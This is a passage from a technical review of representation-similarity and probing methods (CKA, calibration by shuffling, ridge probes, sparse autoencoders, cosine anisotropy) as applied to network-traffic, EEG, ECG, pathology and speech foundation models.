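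The revised *netFound* paper adds more models to the comparison, but its "oracle" row, which gives the CICFlowMeter features themselves a perfect 1.000, is not on the same scale as the other rows. The scores for YaTC, ET-BERT and NetMamba on the four shared datasets are identical to those in the earlier study, which are averages over features scored one at a time. An embedding made of all the CICFlowMeter features would not score 1 under that procedure. If it contained 50 uncorrelated features of equal variance, it would score 1/√50, or 0.14, against each of them. Overlap between features would raise the score. For example, 50 features in five groups of ten exact duplicates would score 1/√5, or 0.45. A score of exactly 1 results only from comparing the whole set with itself, or each feature with itself alone. Readers who compare netFound's 0.155 on Crossmarket with the oracle's 1.000 will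 therefore greatly overestimate how much is missing. A fair reference would be the full feature table's average score under the one-at-a-time procedure, which takes only a few lines of code to compute.

Beltiukov and colleagues claim in their abstract that netFound has "significantly higher alignment with domain-expert features." The large version leads the competing models on the two datasets from controlled settings, scoring 0.155 on Crossmarket against 0.138 for its nearest rival, TrafficFormer. But it trails a rival on each of the two datasets from working networks, scoring 0.046 on CAIDA against TrafficFormer's 0.053, and 0.033 on MAWI against Pcap-Encoder's 0.082. The three sizes of netFound are also hard to compare. The small version has the highest average, 0.102 against 0.094 for the large one, but its embeddings have 512 numbers instead of 1,024. If variance were spread evenly across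 the embedding, the same readable feature would score 0.044 in the small model and 0.031 in the large one.

### Why unrelated data can score high

With few inputs, CKA can make the opposite error. If X and Y contain independent Gaussian noise, with d₁ and d₂ columns of equal variance, ordinary linear CKA over n inputs comes to about

√[d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂))].

For 100 inputs and two 768-number embeddings, this is 0.88. With so many columns and so few inputs, any two different inputs are nearly uncorrelated, while each input is very similar to itself. The diagonal entries therefore dominate both K and L, which makes the two tables look alike.

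The table shows how quickly the problem shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The last column gives the correlation that CCA, without held-out data, would find between one noise feature and 768 columns of noise.

| Inputs | CKA, two 768-number embeddings | CKA, one feature and a 768-number embedding | CCA, one feature and a 768-number embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.094 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.021 | 0.88 |
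| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |

With only one feature, chance inflates CCA by far the most, because CCA can fit its weights to the noise. Chance inflates single-feature CKA less, but a chance score of 0.094 from 100 flows would still be higher than many of the traffic models' real scores. On all 66,000 Crossmarket flows, ET-BERT's chance score would be only about 0.0004, so even its real score of 0.012 is probably more than noise. This assumes the flows are independent, but flows from the same application or session often resemble one another.

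Small medical datasets are more prone to high scores by chance. The seizure-type task, for example, has 105 test segments. Scoring the EEG models' 200-number activations jointly against all 63 expert features on those segments would give about 0.50 even if both were replaced with independent noise of the same dimensions.

#### Removing the diagonal

The standard correction leaves out the comparisons of inputs with themselves. It replaces the numerator tr(KL) with

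[ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)),

where K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred similarity tables with zeros on their diagonals and 1 is a column of ones. The last two terms do the work of centring. The two terms under the square root in CKA's denominator receive the same treatment. The resulting score, called debiased CKA, averages close to zero for unrelated data and can come out slightly negative. Wang and colleagues used it for their captions and pictures. They also repeated part of the analysis with the pairs shuffled, and warn that averaging embeddings can distort the alignment even between unrelated data.

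#### Calibrating against shuffled data

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They keep X fixed, shuffle the rows of Y so that embeddings no longer match their own features, and recompute the score, for example 200 times. They then find a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed no more than 5% of the time, and rescale the original score s:

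s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

With a threshold of 0.88, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.17, and any raw score at or below the threshold becomes 0. In simulations with up to 4,096 inputs and 2,048 dimensions, calibrated scores stayed at zero for independent data while raw scores grew with the number of dimensions. For CKA, the results closely matched those of existing bias corrections.

The same approach can correct for the inflated scores that result when researchers test many layers and report only the best. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so a deeper model can appear to match better just because it has more layers to try. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, take the maximum score across layers, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones. A study that reports the best of 24 layers for each expert feature needs this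 version, because calibrating each layer separately does not remove the inflation.

The correction overturned part of the evidence for the influential Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another score, which counts how many of an image's 10 nearest neighbours are also nearest neighbours of its caption, still had a correlation with capability of about 0.85. The apparent convergence in overall geometry was therefore largely a product of model size, but the agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained after calibration.

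Shuffling has two limits when Y holds expert features. First, it assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If an EEG dataset has 50 segments from each patient, free shuffling also destroys the similarity among one patient's segments, and the threshold may be too low. The shuffles would need to preserve the patient groups. Second, calibration corrects only the bottom of the scale. The formula maps a perfect raw score of 1 to 1, but a single feature usually cannot reach 1 against an embedding with many dimensions. A calibrated score of 0.03 may therefore still belong to a perfectly readable feature.

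#### When the columns are also a sample

Neuroscientists have a further difficulty, because they record only some of the cells in a brain region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the standard debiased CKA is then too low on average. They approximate the expected score as the true CKA multiplied by

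1 / √[ (1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b) ],

where Q is the number of recorded cells and γ is the effective number of dimensions of the full population's activity, for populations a and b. If two populations have exactly the same geometry with 300 dimensions, and the experimenter records 200 cells from each, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues correct for this by also leaving out comparisons of a cell with itself.

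Xiong and colleagues derive the Gaussian formula above for two independent clouds of Gaussian numbers, but they treat its result as an underestimate of a true value of 1. In their setting, the columns are a sample from a much larger population of cells, each with its own random response to every stimulus. Across each full population, all stimuli are equally dissimilar, so the two populations have identical geometries. If the columns are instead the complete representation, the two clouds are unrelated, the true value is 0, and the formula's 0.88 is too high. This second interpretation normally applies to a pretrained model, because the researcher has all 768 numbers and wants to know about those numbers. Corrections designed for sampled cells would instead estimate the similarity between larger populations.

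Xiong and colleagues prove that when researchers sample both inputs and cells, no estimator of CKA, even a corrected one, can be unbiased in every case. In their example, every cell in the first population has the same response pattern. In the second population, a share p of the cells has that pattern and the rest have an unrelated one. The true CKA is then p/√(2p² − 2p + 1), which is not a polynomial in p. But the average value of any estimator based on a fixed number of sampled cells must be a polynomial in p, so the two cannot be equal throughout any range of p.

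The difficulty comes from dividing by estimated quantities. Xiong and colleagues therefore study the centered kernel distance (CKD), which uses the same ingredients without the division:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩,

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of matching entries in the two centred similarity tables, with K and L here divided by the number of columns in X and Y. An unbiased estimator of CKD² exists. Its variance shrinks as the numbers of inputs and cells grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are.

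However, CKD is harder to use with expert features because it depends on scale. Measuring duration in milliseconds instead of seconds can change the result drastically. Dividing each similarity table by its norm removes this dependence, but CKD² then equals 2 − 2·CKA, so the original problem returns. CKD suits comparisons in which both tables have natural, comparable units, such as firing rates in two brain regions. For traffic embeddings and CICFlowMeter statistics, debiased CKA on a large sample is probably better, since its remaining bias is small compared with the effect of the ceiling.

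### When a flexible score selects the wrong model

CCA and linear regression avoid the ceiling because they can amplify low-variance directions, and testing on held-out data guards against fitting noise. But when they are used to decide which of several models matches best, the model with the best score after flexible fitting may not be the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested for this problem in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*.

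The researchers fitted a linear transformation to the embeddings of each of 20 vision models to predict 4.5 million human judgements from a larger dataset in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They then used one model to generate artificial judgements with a realistic amount of human inconsistency, and fitted all 20 models to the artificial data from scratch. The model that had generated the data should have predicted them best on held-out pictures. They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size, using each model in turn as the generator.

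With more data, the right model won more often, but its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of judgements. Chance was 5%, so the method was informative, but its errors were systematic, with some models winning too often on data that others had generated. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to the fitted transformation, which changed the models' geometry, and to the effective number of dimensions after fitting. More data would not fix this, because the transformation had removed some of the differences between the models.

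Earlier comparisons give mixed support to less flexible scores such as CKA. In one, CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, while CCA and linear regression could not. But that study did not test the two more flexible methods on held-out data, so overfitting may explain their failure. In another, CKA ranked the correct architecture highest whenever it was among the candidates, while regression scored on held-out data identified most architectures but not all.

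The traffic models pose a similar choice, although nobody has run this test on them. A regression would show whether flow duration can be predicted from each of the four embeddings. If all four did well, however, small differences in R² would be weak evidence about which model organizes traffic most as an expert would. CKA is better suited to that comparison, provided each model's ceiling is reported with its score. Researchers could check either score by adapting Avitan and Golan's procedure: generate artificial features from one model's embeddings, add realistic noise, and count how often that model scores highest.

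## Predicting expert features from hidden activations

A researcher can train a probe to predict flow duration from ET-BERT's embeddings to test whether they contain it at all, even if it accounts for little of their geometry. The probe's score is easy to misread. A probe can predict a feature well because the feature was already plain in the raw data, because the same patient appears in the training and test sets (in medical data), or because the activations contain something correlated with the feature.

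### The procedure

For a numerical feature, the usual probe is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

1. Divide the inputs into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the data from any one patient, device or capture session in the same set.
2. Run the frozen encoder on every input and record the activations at each layer. Average them over tokens (and, for EEG, over electrodes) to get one vector h per input.
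3. Rescale the activations and the feature y, using statistics from the training set only.
4. For each layer and each of several penalties α, find the weights w and intercept b that minimize Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖² over the training set.
5. Choose the layer and penalty that predict best on the validation set.
6. Score that probe once on the test set:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the feature's mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. On new data, a bad probe can score below 0.

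The ridge penalty stops a probe with hundreds of weights from overfitting a small training set. It also makes the probe somewhat sensitive to variance, so ridge regression falls between CKA, which weights directions by their variance, and ordinary regression, which ignores it. If a feature lies exactly along a principal axis with variance λ, ridge regression on n inputs shrinks the prediction by a factor of nλ/(nλ + α). With 1,000 inputs and a variance of 0.001, the factor is 0.5 when α is 1, and R² is 0.75. When α is 100, the factor is 0.01 and R² is 0.02. A researcher who tried only the larger penalty would miss a feature that the activations contain exactly.

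The averaging in step 2 can also hide a feature. For example, averaging over electrodes removes the correlation between two electrodes unless the network has already computed something like it within each token.

### What the EEG probes found

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* applies this procedure to 945 combinations of model, task and feature, testing 12 layers and four penalties for each. It counts 847 combinations (89.6%) as encoded, and each of the 63 features is encoded in at least one model and task. Frequency features are the easiest to predict, with a median R² between 0.7 and 0.85 in every pairing of model and task. Cross-frequency coupling and cross-channel relations have moderate scores in most pairings. In CSBrain and CBraMod, features are usually predicted best from the lower to middle layers, while in LaBraM the best layers span a wider range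 of depths. Probing only the final layer would therefore have understated what these models encode.

The bar for counting as encoded is far below those medians. A feature must meet four conditions on the validation set:

- R² of at least 0.04 at its best layer
- a lead of at least 0.01 over two control probes, one trained on shuffled feature values and one on Gaussian noise
- a lead of at least 0.002 over the second-best layer
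- for a feature with several columns, no column contributing more than 90% of the total R²

An R² of 0.04 requires a correlation of only about 0.2 between predictions and true values. Most of the features have six columns, such as the mean and the maximum across electrodes, and the study averages R² over them after setting negative values to 0. A feature could count as "encoded" with an R² of 0.20 in one column, 0.04 in another and 0 in the other four. The label therefore includes features that are barely predictable as well as features that are predicted almost exactly.

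The seizure-type task has only 86 validation segments. Even if those segments were independent, unrelated data would produce a correlation of 0.2 or more about 3% of the time, and picking the best of 12 layers raises that chance. The study also uses the same validation data to choose the layer and penalty and to decide which features pass, which biases the count upward. It scores a separate test set too, but the figure of 847 comes from validation. None of this could produce a median R² of 0.7, so the result for frequency features is much more reliable than the overall pass rate.

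However, requiring the best layer to have a lead over the second-best can exclude features that are clearly present. A feature that is equally readable at two neighbouring layers fails, and some of the 98 failures may be of this kind.

The two controls, shuffled values and noise, add little to the test. Neither is related to the activations, so a probe trained on either will score close to 0 on new patients. If a control scores 0.03 or less, any feature that reaches 0.04 already has the required lead over it. The controls could catch a software error or an unusually lucky fit, but they don't address the problems below.

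### A probe that learns the task itself

A sufficiently flexible probe can compute a feature instead of extracting it from the activations. In the extreme case, a probe as large as the encoder could learn to score sleep stages from almost any reversible transformation of the signal, given enough labelled recordings.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far a probe's accuracy on grammatical properties, such as part of speech, exceeds what it can achieve by memorizing words. They assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that label. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early pretrained language model,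 popular probes with hidden layers had low selectivity, and linear probes were more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer but were substantially less selective.

The EEG study's shuffled targets are a different kind of control from random word labels. A word keeps its random label in the test set, so a probe can score well by memorizing it. Shuffled feature values have no such pattern, so even an enormous probe would score about 0. For a continuous signal, a closer equivalent to random word labels might be the output of a small random network applied to the raw recording, which is computable from the input but has no clinical meaning. If a probe predicted that output as well as it predicted alpha-band energy, its score for alpha-band energy would be weak evidence about the encoder. The risk of such a misleading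 score is small for a linear probe on 200 numbers and grows with the size of the probe.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take into account how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. They divide the data into blocks, and before each block they both train the same probe on all the earlier ones. The better the probe predicts the next labels, the fewer bits the sender needs. The total is

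L = Σₖ −log₂ pₖ(labels in block k | activations in block k),

where pₖ is the probability given by the probe trained on the blocks before k.

Suppose we encode 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take one bit each. With one embedding, the probe learns quickly and the other 900 labels take 0.2 bits each, so the total is 280 bits. With another, the next 400 labels take 0.8 bits each and the last 500 take 0.2, so the total is 520 bits. Both probes end up predicting equally well, but the first embedding makes the feature much easier to learn. Voita and Titov proposed the measure because accuracy often failed to distinguish pretrained networks from randomly initialized ones, or real labels from random ones.

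### Features that need no pretraining to read

A linear probe can score well on an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio showed with random weights and handwritten digits. Running the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network measures how much of a score is possible without training. McGrath and colleagues made both comparisons for AlphaZero, using the network at the start of training as the untrained copy. The EEG study reports neither baseline, so its 89.6% does not show how much pretraining contributed.

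In network traffic, a probe on the raw input can be a strong baseline. An IP header stores the packet's length in two bytes, so a linear probe on raw header bytes can recover the length exactly, as 256 times the first byte plus the second. If YaTC, which reads headers, received those bytes, a high score for packet length would not be evidence that it had learned anything in pretraining.

For EEG frequency features, the raw-input baseline is too easy to beat. Reversing the sign of every voltage in a signal leaves its energy unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum of its samples. A linear probe on raw samples will therefore usually fail to predict band energy. An untrained network could do much better. If it passes the signal through random filters, discards negative values and averages over time, each output grows with the strength of the frequencies that its filter lets through.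 A linear probe could combine 200 such outputs into a rough estimate of the energy in each band. The frequency features, which have the best scores in the EEG study, are therefore among those that most need an untrained-network baseline.

The models' design is another reason for caution. CBraMod computes a Fourier spectrum of each short stretch of signal when processing its input, and LaBraM's pretraining includes predicting Fourier spectra. It is therefore hard to accept the study's description of the models as "trained without any inductive bias toward hand-crafted features". Probing untrained copies with several random seeds would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learned weights.

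### Leakage between the training and test sets

Suppose 80% of a feature's variance lies between patients and 20% within them. If a researcher assigns recording segments to the training and test sets at random, most patients will appear in both. A probe could then reach an R² of 0.8 by identifying each patient from the activations and predicting that patient's average value, without using any information specific to the segment. Splitting by patient, as the EEG study does, prevents this. The equivalent for traffic is to hold out whole devices, sites or capture days, because flows from one session share addresses, software and network conditions.

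Information can also leak through preprocessing, for example if the researcher rescales the activations using the mean of the whole dataset. Choosing a layer, model or unit by its test score has a similar effect, because the best score is partly due to luck.

### Features predicted through a correlate

Suppose an embedding contains a flow's packet count exactly and nothing else about its duration. If the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the dataset, a probe for duration will reach an R² of 0.81. Splitting the data correctly and using a simple probe won't reveal that this score comes from packet count, because the correlation holds in the test set too. The same problem affects the EEG features, because anything that raises the whole signal's amplitude, such as an amplifier setting, raises the energy in all five frequency bands. A probe that uses only overall amplitude will therefore partly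 predict each band's energy.

In *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, Ndubuisi (2026) tested directly for such correlates in 285 breast cancer patients with both microscope images of their tumours and measurements of gene activity. The features to predict were four gene programmes, each a score for a group of related genes. For each of 11 frozen image models, Ndubuisi averaged the embeddings of about 200 image tiles per patient and fitted ridge regression, keeping each patient's data within one cross-validation fold. Rank correlations between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.56. All 44 pairings of model and programme had the smallest p-value possible with 10,000 shuffles of the patients' scores.

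Ndubuisi also fitted simpler predictors to 284 of the same patients. Without this comparison, a conventional probing study might have concluded that the models read gene activity from the shapes of cells. One predictor used only tissue composition, meaning the proportions of the slide occupied by carcinoma, supporting tissue, dead tissue and so on. Another used 54 features based on cell counts. The table compares their rank correlations with those of UNI2, the strongest image model.

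| Gene programme | Tissue composition | 54 cell-count features | UNI2 embedding | Embedding and composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor/luminal | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| Proliferation | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Basal | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| Immune | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.562 |

Composition predicted the basal programme, which is characteristic of an aggressive type of breast cancer, almost as well as the embedding did, and the difference of 0.024 was not statistically significant (p = 0.77). For the other three programmes, the embedding outperformed composition by 0.28 to 0.48, so composition can't account for most of what the embedding predicts.

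The cell-count features scored 0.043 to 0.085 below the embedding, depending on the programme. Ndubuisi treats the embedding as better in each comparison but gives no p-values alongside these margins. The embedding's lead of about 0.28 over composition had a p-value of 0.003, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.09. If the comparisons with cell counts are similarly uncertain, all of their margins could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the analysis, the cell counts scored higher than the embedding on the immune programme, 0.518 to 0.470, because Ndubuisi had chosen a weaker image model from an incomplete benchmark.

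Similar scores don't prove that two predictors rely on the same information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) recommends giving the probe the baseline features and the embedding together, then measuring the improvement over the baseline alone. In the breast-cancer table, adding the embedding to composition raises the basal score by only 0.028, which supports the explanation that the embedding predicts the basal programme largely through composition. It raises the immune score by 0.480. The table has no row combining cell counts with the embedding, so the two could have similar scores while capturing partly different information.

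Equipment can also be a correlate. In a separate analysis, Ndubuisi correlated the main axes of the patient embeddings with thousands of tissue measurements. Scanner resolution correlated at about 0.58 with each of the two largest axes. Adjusting for resolution left only 6,845 of the 14,610 significant associations. The analysis could not adjust for hospital or staining batch because the matched data did not include them. Researchers can also balance a likely correlate in the sample if they can measure it, as Conneau and colleagues did with sentence length and tree depth.

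### Information or ease of extraction

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the preference for simple probes. An encoder loses no information about its input if it gives every input a different vector. Embeddings consist of many real numbers, so two different sentences almost never have exactly the same embedding. In principle, then, the embedding contains all the information in the sentence about every grammatical property, even if the network is untrained. A researcher who wants to estimate that information should use the most accurate probe available, because a weak probe gives too low an estimate. Anyone who prefers a simple probe must instead be measuring how easy the information is to extract, and should define what "easy" means.

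Separate work from around the same time offers one such definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a chosen family of predictors V can use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can grow as a network processes its input. Encryption is an example of the opposite. With a fixed key, an encrypted payload preserves all the information in the original text, but no practical probe can use it. Pimentel and others responded to their own criticism in *Pareto Probing* (2020), which plots a probe's accuracy against its complexity instead of settling on one level of complexity in advance.

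This debate affects how to interpret the EEG result more than whether it is valid. An R² of 0.8 for band energy means that a linear function of 200 averaged activations can recover most of its variation. This is useful to know because operators often put a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, and that classifier can use only information that a linear function can extract. But a low score doesn't show that the encoder discarded the feature. Probing also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers, and testing that requires an intervention inside the network.

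### Searching for single units that match clinical features

A stricter standard of accessibility requires a single number to track the feature. Each coordinate of an embedding usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers often first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They train it without clinical labels and then check which directions match known features.

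In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi, Naik and a co-author (2026) applied this to CSFM, a model of ECG recordings. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries, called atoms, on about nine million tokens from 150,000 recordings, with an average of 128 atoms active per token. For each of 16 diagnoses, they then searched for the atom that best separated recordings with the diagnosis from those without it. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. At the last layer, the best atoms averaged 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the model's own 768 dimensions. For abnormal waveform shapes, the figures were 0.90 and 0.83. A random-noise control stayed near 0.5.

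Duan and colleagues chose the best atoms and dimensions on the same test set they used for scoring, and they had over ten times as many atoms as dimensions to choose from. This favors the atoms, but with about 15,000 test recordings the bias is probably small compared with a gap of 0.10. Pooling could matter more, because they score an atom by its maximum over a recording's 1,200 tokens but average the model's own activations for their full linear probes. If they also averaged the single dimensions, averaging would dilute a brief event, such as one premature heartbeat, that the maximum would preserve. Part of the atoms' advantage would then come from taking the maximum.

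Clinical information was also spread over many atoms. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, the best single atom reached 0.684, while a linear probe on all the atoms reached 0.875. Across the 16 diagnoses, full probes did nearly as well on the ordinary activations (0.929) as on the atoms (0.946).

A second ECG study used stronger controls and got a different result. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) compared six frozen models, including CSFM, on 49 measurements such as heart rate and the duration of the heart's electrical activation. For each measurement, Duan used training recordings to choose the best unit, then scored it on different patients. The controls included 20 dictionaries of random directions, each the same size as the trained ones. The table gives the average absolute correlation with the measurements for dictionaries of 6,144 entries.

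| Model | Ridge probe on all 768 dimensions | Best single dimension | Best dictionary entry | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.764 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.651 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.766 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.726 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.665 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.725 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

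Duan emphasizes that the trained entries beat the random ones by 0.034 to 0.088. But in all six models, one of the model's own dimensions matched the measurements better than any dictionary entry chosen in the same way, even though there were far fewer dimensions to choose from. The sparse autoencoder made these measurements harder to find in a single number. This doesn't strictly contradict the CADENCE result, which concerns mostly diagnoses and a dictionary trained on individual tokens, but it does mean that atoms don't always outperform ordinary dimensions. A large search over random directions, without any learned dictionary, still found correlations of 0.19 to 0.29.

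Dictionary entries did better in a different test, in which Duan adjusted a few units to shift a probe's reading of one measurement. Adjusting dictionary entries disturbed unrelated readings less than adjusting the model's own dimensions did. This held in five models, for the 5 to 15 measurements per model that passed a preliminary check. However, the entries vary between training runs, so a named entry from one run may have no close counterpart in another. On a second ECG dataset, matched entries from runs with different random seeds had a stability score of only 0.29 to 0.38, while the subspaces they spanned overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78.

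Matching can also fail in a field with precise theory. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Walrus, a model that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. They sorted more than 20,000 features using enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid rotates. Some features recurred in similar roles across different simulations of shear flow, where neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. But the pattern was intermittent and didn't correspond cleanly to the standard ways of breaking down such a flow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave open whether this reflects the model or the limits of examining one layer with one sparse autoencoder.

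### Directions for speech sounds

A feature can also correspond to a consistent direction through the whole embedding. The consonants [b] and [p] differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do [d] and [t]. If voicing has its own direction, the step from [t] to [d] should also lead from [p] to [b]:

r[b] ≈ r[p] + (r[d] − r[t]),

where r is a sound's embedding, averaged over its duration. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested such analogies for 19 phonological features in three speech models pretrained on English. They counted an analogy as successful if the right-hand side was more similar to [b] than a random other sound was, but less similar than another recording of [b]. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

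On English recordings, 94% of 236 sets of four sounds passed in HuBERT's last layer, 92% in WavLM's last layer and 61% in a middle layer of wav2vec 2.0. Two standard descriptions of the sound spectrum, used as raw-input baselines, reached 19% and 0%. On recordings from 95 other languages, 68% of the sets included a sound absent from the English data. WavLM still reached 93% on these recordings, but HuBERT fell to 45% and wav2vec 2.0 to 39%.

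Choi and colleagues also tested whether the distance moved along a feature's direction matters. They computed the direction as the difference between the average embeddings of sounds with and without the feature, added multiples of it to WavLM's activations, and converted the result back into audio with a separately trained network. For eight features, acoustic measurements of the audio changed steadily with the multiple, as phonetics predicts. The voicing direction, for instance, appears to represent how voiced a sound is as well as whether it is voiced.

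The 0% for the mel spectrogram, one of the baselines, should be interpreted with care, because the cosine test can fail even when the analogy is exact on average. Let σ² be the variance among recordings of one sound and τ² the variance between the averages of different sounds. If all the vectors share a large common component, ranking them by cosine is nearly the same as ranking them by squared distance. The analogy combines three noisy recordings, so its expected squared distance from a recording of [b] is 4σ². The expected squared distance between a recording of a random other sound and the recording of [b] is 2σ² + 2τ². The analogy is therefore expected to be closer only if σ² is smaller than τ², however consistent the voicing direction is. A linear probe could still read voicing from the spectrogram, because its intercept absorbs the common component and its weights can favour the directions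 in which voicing stands out from the noise.

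## What cosine similarity means when embeddings crowd together

Studies that edit an input usually report the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after the edit. For two vectors u and v, this is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. How much change a value of 0.98 indicates depends on how similar unrelated inputs are in the same model. If random pairs of flows average 0.70, an edit that yields a cosine of 0.98 with the original has changed the embedding little, but if random pairs average 0.99, the edited flow is less similar to its original than two unrelated flows typically are to each other.

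### How crowded the traffic models are

Researchers call this crowding anisotropy and measure it by A, the mean cosine similarity of random pairs of embeddings. Because a cosine is a sum over coordinates, they can also calculate each coordinate's contribution. The mean cosine contribution (MCC) of coordinate k is the average of u_k v_k / (|u| |v|) over the same pairs (u, v), and the MCCs of all coordinates add up to A. Beltiukov and colleagues computed A and the MCCs for their four traffic models.

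| Model | Crossmarket | CIC-APT-IIoT24 | CIC-IDS2017 | CAIDA | MAWI | Largest MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetMamba | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02–0.03 |
| YaTC | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.19–0.27 |
| ET-BERT | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.01–0.02 |
| netFound | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.01–0.02 |

In YaTC, coordinate 129 of 192 contributes the most to the mean cosine on all five datasets. Its share is 22% to 31%, while an equal share would be about 0.5%. Since the datasets are so different, this coordinate's large share is probably a property of the model rather than of the traffic.

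Beltiukov and colleagues infer that this coordinate captures a disproportionate share of YaTC's variance, but MCC does not measure variance. For independently drawn pairs, a coordinate's MCC is the square of its average value across embeddings scaled to length 1. A coordinate with nearly the same large value for every flow would have a high MCC and almost no variance.

A low value of A is not a sign of quality either, since random vectors score 0.00 in the revised *netFound*. Beltiukov and colleagues describe anisotropy there as a diagnostic rather than a way to rank models. They report 0.55 to 0.76 for the new large netFound. Their value for ET-BERT on CAIDA is 0.87, compared with 0.71 in the earlier study, although both studies used the published weights. Small differences in A between papers are therefore weak evidence about the models.

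### What subtracting the mean does

Suppose each embedding is x = μ + e, where μ is the average embedding and e is the flow's individual variation, with a total variance of σ² over all coordinates. For two random flows, the dot product averages |μ|² and the squared length averages |μ|² + σ². If lengths do not vary much, then

A ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²).

A mean cosine of 0.99 implies |μ|² = 99σ², so the shared offset is about ten times as long as the typical individual variation. At 0.69, it is only 1.5 times as long.

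The offset does not affect a linear probe, because the intercept absorbs it, or CKA, which centres the columns first. A set of embeddings with a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 can therefore hold the same linearly readable information as one with a mean of 0.

Centred cosine removes the offset by subtracting the average embedding μ from both vectors before measuring the angle. For example, if a model's average embedding is (10, 0), two flows with embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a raw cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Their centred cosine is −1, because subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

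When both embeddings lie at a typical distance from the average embedding, a raw cosine c corresponds to a centred cosine of about 1 − (1 − c)/(1 − A). The table applies this formula to a raw cosine of 0.98.

| Mean cosine of random pairs | Centred cosine when the raw cosine is 0.98 |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | −1.00 |

Readers can apply the formula to published results, but rounding makes the answer very imprecise when a model's embeddings crowd together. If a paper reports c as 0.98 for an edit and A as 0.99 for random pairs, 1 − c could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 and 1 − A from 0.005 to 0.015, so their ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Reporting similarities to four decimal places would fix this.

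Researchers should also estimate μ from unedited inputs and subtract the same μ from the edited ones. If they subtract the edited inputs' own average instead, any shift the edit causes in every embedding will disappear from the result.

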